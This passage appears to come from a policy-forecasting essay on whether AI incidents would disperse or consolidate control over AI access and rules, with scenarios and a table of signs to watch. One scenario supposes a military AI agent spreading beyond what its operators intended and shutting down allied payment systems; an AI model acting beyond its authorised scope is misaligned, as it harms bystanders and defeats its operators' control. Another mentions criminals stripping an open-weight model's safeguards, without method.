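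The Commerce Department might force the lab to withdraw the model, as it did with Fable 5, and then restore access for approved customers first. That would consolidate access for a while. Hospitals could meanwhile switch to other labs or rent an open-weight model, which would leave access slightly more dispersed than before.

Deaths could also shift rulemaking from the states back to Congress, if they led enough members of both parties to pass a single national standard over a veto. Access could become concentrated again if hospital insurers agreed to cover only two or three vetted models. Few hospitals could ignore that restriction, even without a government order.

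#### A military AI agent harms allies

Suppose an American military agent attacks a criminal group's servers, spreads further than its operators intended, and shuts down card payments in Canada and Germany for two days.

American states have no jurisdiction over military operations, so a military AI incident would hardly disperse rule-making within the United States. Congress could hold hearings, but the military would keep much of the evidence secret. If officials persuaded the public that the unit involved had lacked money or staff, it might even get a larger budget.

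Canada and Germany would have good reason to rely less on American AI. They could move some public services to open-weight models within months and start inspecting American systems themselves. Training a competitive national model would take longer and still require American chips. After the Snowden disclosures, most European customers stayed with American cloud companies, so angry speeches would be weak evidence of lasting change.

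A leak could disperse oversight in the United States, especially if it showed that commanders had ignored warnings. Congress might then require an outside board to approve similar operations. The US government could slow its allies' move away from American AI by offering them a say in decisions about such agents. Allies would also have less reason to abandon American AI if investigators found that a foreign government had hijacked the agent.

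#### Criminals use an open-weight model

Suppose extortionists remove the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and use it to shut down pumps at 30 American water utilities.

This is the most likely of the three to consolidate control, even though nobody could recall the model. The public would blame a foreign developer and criminals it couldn't reach. Officials already have plans for restricting Chinese models, and the president could try several of those plans without Congress. American companies could easily switch to closed models, so a ban on commercial use would cost them less than a ban on all AI. Cities could remove the model from their own computers, but that would support the federal effort.

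Other countries might not follow. If their companies kept using Chinese models, access would consolidate in the United States and stay dispersed elsewhere.

Control would be less likely to consolidate if investigators never identified the model. The case for a ban would be weaker if there were evidence that the utilities had restored their pumps with an open-weight model after closed models refused to help. A court might also rule that published weights are protected speech, which would keep new releases legal.

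### Signs to watch

| Period | Signs of dispersal | Signs of consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Several states or countries open their own investigations; customers switch to other models | One agency holds all the evidence; a federal order restricts a model and lets approved users back first |
| First three months | State bills pass at least one chamber; a federal draft sets a floor; foreign governments budget money for substitutes | Leaders of both parties back one bill that preempts state law; courts leave executive orders in force; labs accept a single gatekeeper |
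| First year | New state laws take effect; outside auditors publish findings; the largest providers lose share | Temporary restrictions become permanent; small companies leave the market; states repeal or stop enforcing their laws |

In the first week, the legal form of a government order matters more than its tone. A license requirement can force a model offline the same day, while a statement that "all options are open" doesn't commit anyone to act. Whether the order has an end date also matters, because an early shift of power may not last, as COVID-19 showed.

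What state legislatures do in the three months after an incident depends partly on the calendar. Most have adjourned by July and won't return until January, so inaction after a July incident would be weaker evidence that they don't plan to respond than inaction after a February one. The number of bills introduced is also a poor indicator, since most never become law. Bills that pass a chamber or win a governor's support are more informative.

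After a year, forecasters can check some results with the effective number of controllers from the first section. If the largest AI provider handled 50 percent of requests before the incident and still does, access has probably not dispersed much, however many customers said they would leave. For rules, forecasters can check whether a state or city has used a new power against a company that objected, and whether the courts allowed it.
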